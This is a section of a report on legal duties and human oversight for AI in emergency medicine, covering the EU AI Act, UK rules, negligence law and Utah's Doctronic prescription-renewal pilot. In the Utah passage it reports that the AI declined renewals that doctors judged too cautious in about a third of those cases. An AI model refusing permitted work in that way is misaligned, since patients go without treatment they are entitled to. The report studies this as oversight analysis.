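The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for triaging emergency patients. They also include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a purpose-built diagnostic assistant will usually be high-risk.

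The maker's main oversight duty is in Article 14. A high-risk system has to allow the people overseeing it to:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the hospital, which the Act calls a deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the maker and suspend use.

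These duties fit an emergency department fairly well. A consultant who isn't allowed to switch the system off at night doesn't have the necessary authority, and the logs would help reviewers find out what a doctor saw. The duties are weakest on making sure doctors have time to check. "Support" could reasonably include enough staff to do the checking, but the Act sets no figure, and a hospital could assign oversight to a consultant who already has too many patients. Awareness of automation bias is also little protection, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

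None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July postponed the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include emergency triage, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they were postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A triage tool may therefore have to comply eight months before a diagnostic assistant, and a product that does both could fall into both categories.

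*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the amendments also include a way to limit the Act in certain sectors. It is therefore uncertain how much of the Act will eventually apply to medical devices in addition to device law. Until the new dates, European hospitals depend mainly on device law, which focuses on the product and contains much less on who supervises it during a shift.

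### The United Kingdom and the professional bodies

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The British rules date from 2002, and makers can certify products in the lowest risk class themselves. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

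NHS England's safety standards deal more directly with hospitals. DCB0129 requires the maker of a health IT system to identify hazards and show how it has reduced them. DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that installs the system, under a clinical safety officer who must be a registered clinician. This helps in emergency care because the officer can ask what happens in the department at 3 a.m., which the maker can't know. But the officer's job is to approve the system and its safeguards, not to check its advice about individual patients.

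The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses UK doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI, as with any other tool, so a doctor can't answer a complaint simply by saying that the software recommended the treatment. RCEM's sign-off rule also makes it hard for AI to replace the senior review of the woman with chest pain.

The American College of Emergency Physicians' policy on physician assistants and nurse practitioners similarly describes care by, or supervised by, a fully qualified emergency physician as the gold standard. The policy is about people, not software, but it would be odd to demand that a physician supervise a trained nurse practitioner and not a language model.

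These professional rules make clear who is accountable for a decision, but they do much less to ensure that the doctor has time to make it well. Departments already miss many of the senior reviews that RCEM requires, and adding the review of AI output to consultants' duties won't by itself increase staffing.

### A chatbot on a doctor's phone

Suppose the junior doctor types the woman's symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot. Whether device law in the US, the EU and the UK covers the chatbot depends heavily on what its maker intends it to do. If the company sells it as a general assistant and makes no medical claims, the law usually won't apply, even though the doctor is using it for diagnosis.

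The hospital's own safeguards are missing too. The hospital hasn't tested the chatbot on its patients, doesn't know which version the doctor used and has no copy of the answer. If the woman comes back with a torn aorta, reviewers may never learn that a chatbot suggested a strained muscle. The company could also change the model overnight, and no one in the department would retest it on old cases.

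The chatbot may still give better advice than certified software, since models with medical training had no clear advantage in the chest-pain simulation. But nobody can find out how often informal use goes wrong.

A doctor who uses an ordinary chatbot must still follow confidentiality law for anything that identifies the patient, and the GMC and the courts would judge the doctor's decision as they would any other. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's obligations. Once the high-risk rules apply, this could include a hospital that told its nurses to use an ordinary chatbot for triage.

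### One patient, two mistakes

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that someone who owed her a duty of care fell below the required standard and harmed her as a result. In England, a doctor meets the standard by acting in a way that a responsible body of doctors would support (*Bolam*, 1957), provided that their view stands up to logical analysis (*Bolitho*, 1997). American courts generally ask what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done. Courts in both countries judge whether the doctor acted reasonably, and the AI's advice is only part of the evidence.

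**The doctor follows a wrong suggestion.** The AI suggests a strained muscle, the junior doctor agrees, and the woman goes home and dies of a heart attack. If her second troponin level had risen and the doctor didn't check the result, the doctor was probably negligent. A responsible doctor reads the results of tests they order, and the AI's suggestion is a poor excuse for not doing so. If both troponins and the ECG were normal and a consultant had reviewed her, the decision may have been reasonable even though it was wrong.

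A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example if its audits showed that the AI often missed heart attacks and the hospital did nothing.

A claim against the maker is harder to predict, partly because the maker will argue that the doctor should have caught the error. The EU is making such claims easier with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The patient's family would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. One wrong answer wouldn't necessarily prove a defect, since no diagnostic product is always right.

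**The doctor rejects a correct suggestion.** The AI lists a torn aorta first, but the doctor dismisses the suggestion, and the woman later dies at home from the tear. The doctor isn't negligent just because the AI was right. They may have a defence if they measured the blood pressure in both arms, asked about the pain and recorded why they thought a scan wasn't needed, because other responsible doctors might have done the same. A doctor who closed the alert without reading it would have a much weaker defence, although the hospital may share the blame if the system often raised false alarms.

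The family would also have to prove that the rejection caused her death. English courts ask whether she would more likely than not have survived with proper care. The claim can succeed if prompt surgery would have given her a 70% chance of survival, but it normally fails if the chance was 40%, even though the mistake took away a real chance of living. Some American states allow partial compensation for a lost chance.

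The standard of care may change. If most emergency doctors come to use a reliable AI to check for torn aortas, not using one could eventually count as negligence.

### How mock jurors judge the two mistakes

Experiments suggest that jurors judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting a correct AI suggestion. In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues published one such experiment, with 1,334 American adults, in *NEJM AI*. Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it.

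When both the radiologist and the AI missed the brain bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient, compared with about 73% when only the radiologist missed it. For the lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes tended to make them more lenient toward the radiologist, so evidence about false alarms could matter in a real trial.

In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting advice to give the standard dose, but not for rejecting advice to give an unusual one.

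The two experiments don't show how an emergency doctor would fare in court, because the participants read short descriptions and didn't hear lawyers or witnesses. In England, judges normally decide clinical negligence cases without a jury. Still, American doctors may reasonably fear that a recorded AI warning will count against them, which gives them a reason to order the scan whenever the AI mentions a torn aorta. Some of those scans would save lives, though many would be needless.

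### What courts have decided

In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts haven't settled when an AI company is liable for a patient's injury, mostly because few people have brought such claims.

Rulings on mistakes by hospital staff give some idea of how courts may treat mistakes by AI. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court found the trust liable for the misleading information, although the receptionist had no medical training. A hospital would struggle to argue that it was not liable if its waiting-room chatbot made the same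 mistake.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, in a case outside medicine. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case involved a few hundred dollars and doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to imagine a court accepting the same argument from a hospital.

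### Utah's exception

Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew some prescriptions by itself. Everywhere else discussed in this report, a licensed person must approve a prescription. The Utah pilot is outside emergency care and covers patients who already take the drug.

Utah's 12-month contract with a company called Doctronic lets an AI authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed professional has already prescribed (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. It may renew only drugs on an agreed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances and injections.

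A patient first proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against a national database and passes the case to a clinician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. Doctronic must send monthly reports to the state, including how often doctors agree with the AI.

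Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Under the contract, the state also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, which acknowledges that the clinician has little or no part in the decision. Patients can still sue Doctronic, which told Marketplace that it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

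The plan has doctors review every renewal in the first phase, 10% of cases in the second and a random sample in the third. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the published results were collected while doctors were reviewing every renewal.

Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and a second doctor reviewed the rest. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in about a third of those.

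The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. That second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the roughly 65 renewals that the first had approved, and had questioned 9% of them, another six would have been in dispute. The sample was also small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

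About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Disagreements between the AI and doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

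Doctors' organisations object to the principle. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in April it called for the system to be suspended immediately. It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. That addresses the concern for current patients but not for patients in later phases. If about two in 72 approvals are still unsuitable when doctors check only 10% of cases, most of the unsuitable ones will reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them.

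The American College of Physicians also opposes renewing prescriptions without a doctor's review at the time, since a request for more tablets can be the first sign that a patient is getting worse. This concern is reasonable, but AI renewals should be compared with current practice. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If that is true, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be more thorough than usual practice. A patient who can't get a renewal may also stop taking the drug.

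ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported in October that Utah had added three more pilots, including one for first prescriptions for acne. Treating acne is much less urgent and risky than giving a blood thinner to a woman with chest pain and a recent ulcer. An acne patient can usually wait a day for a doctor if the software's answer is uncertain, and the wrong cream is rarely fatal. An emergency department could still follow the order of Utah's phases, with doctors checking every case until the results justify checking fewer.
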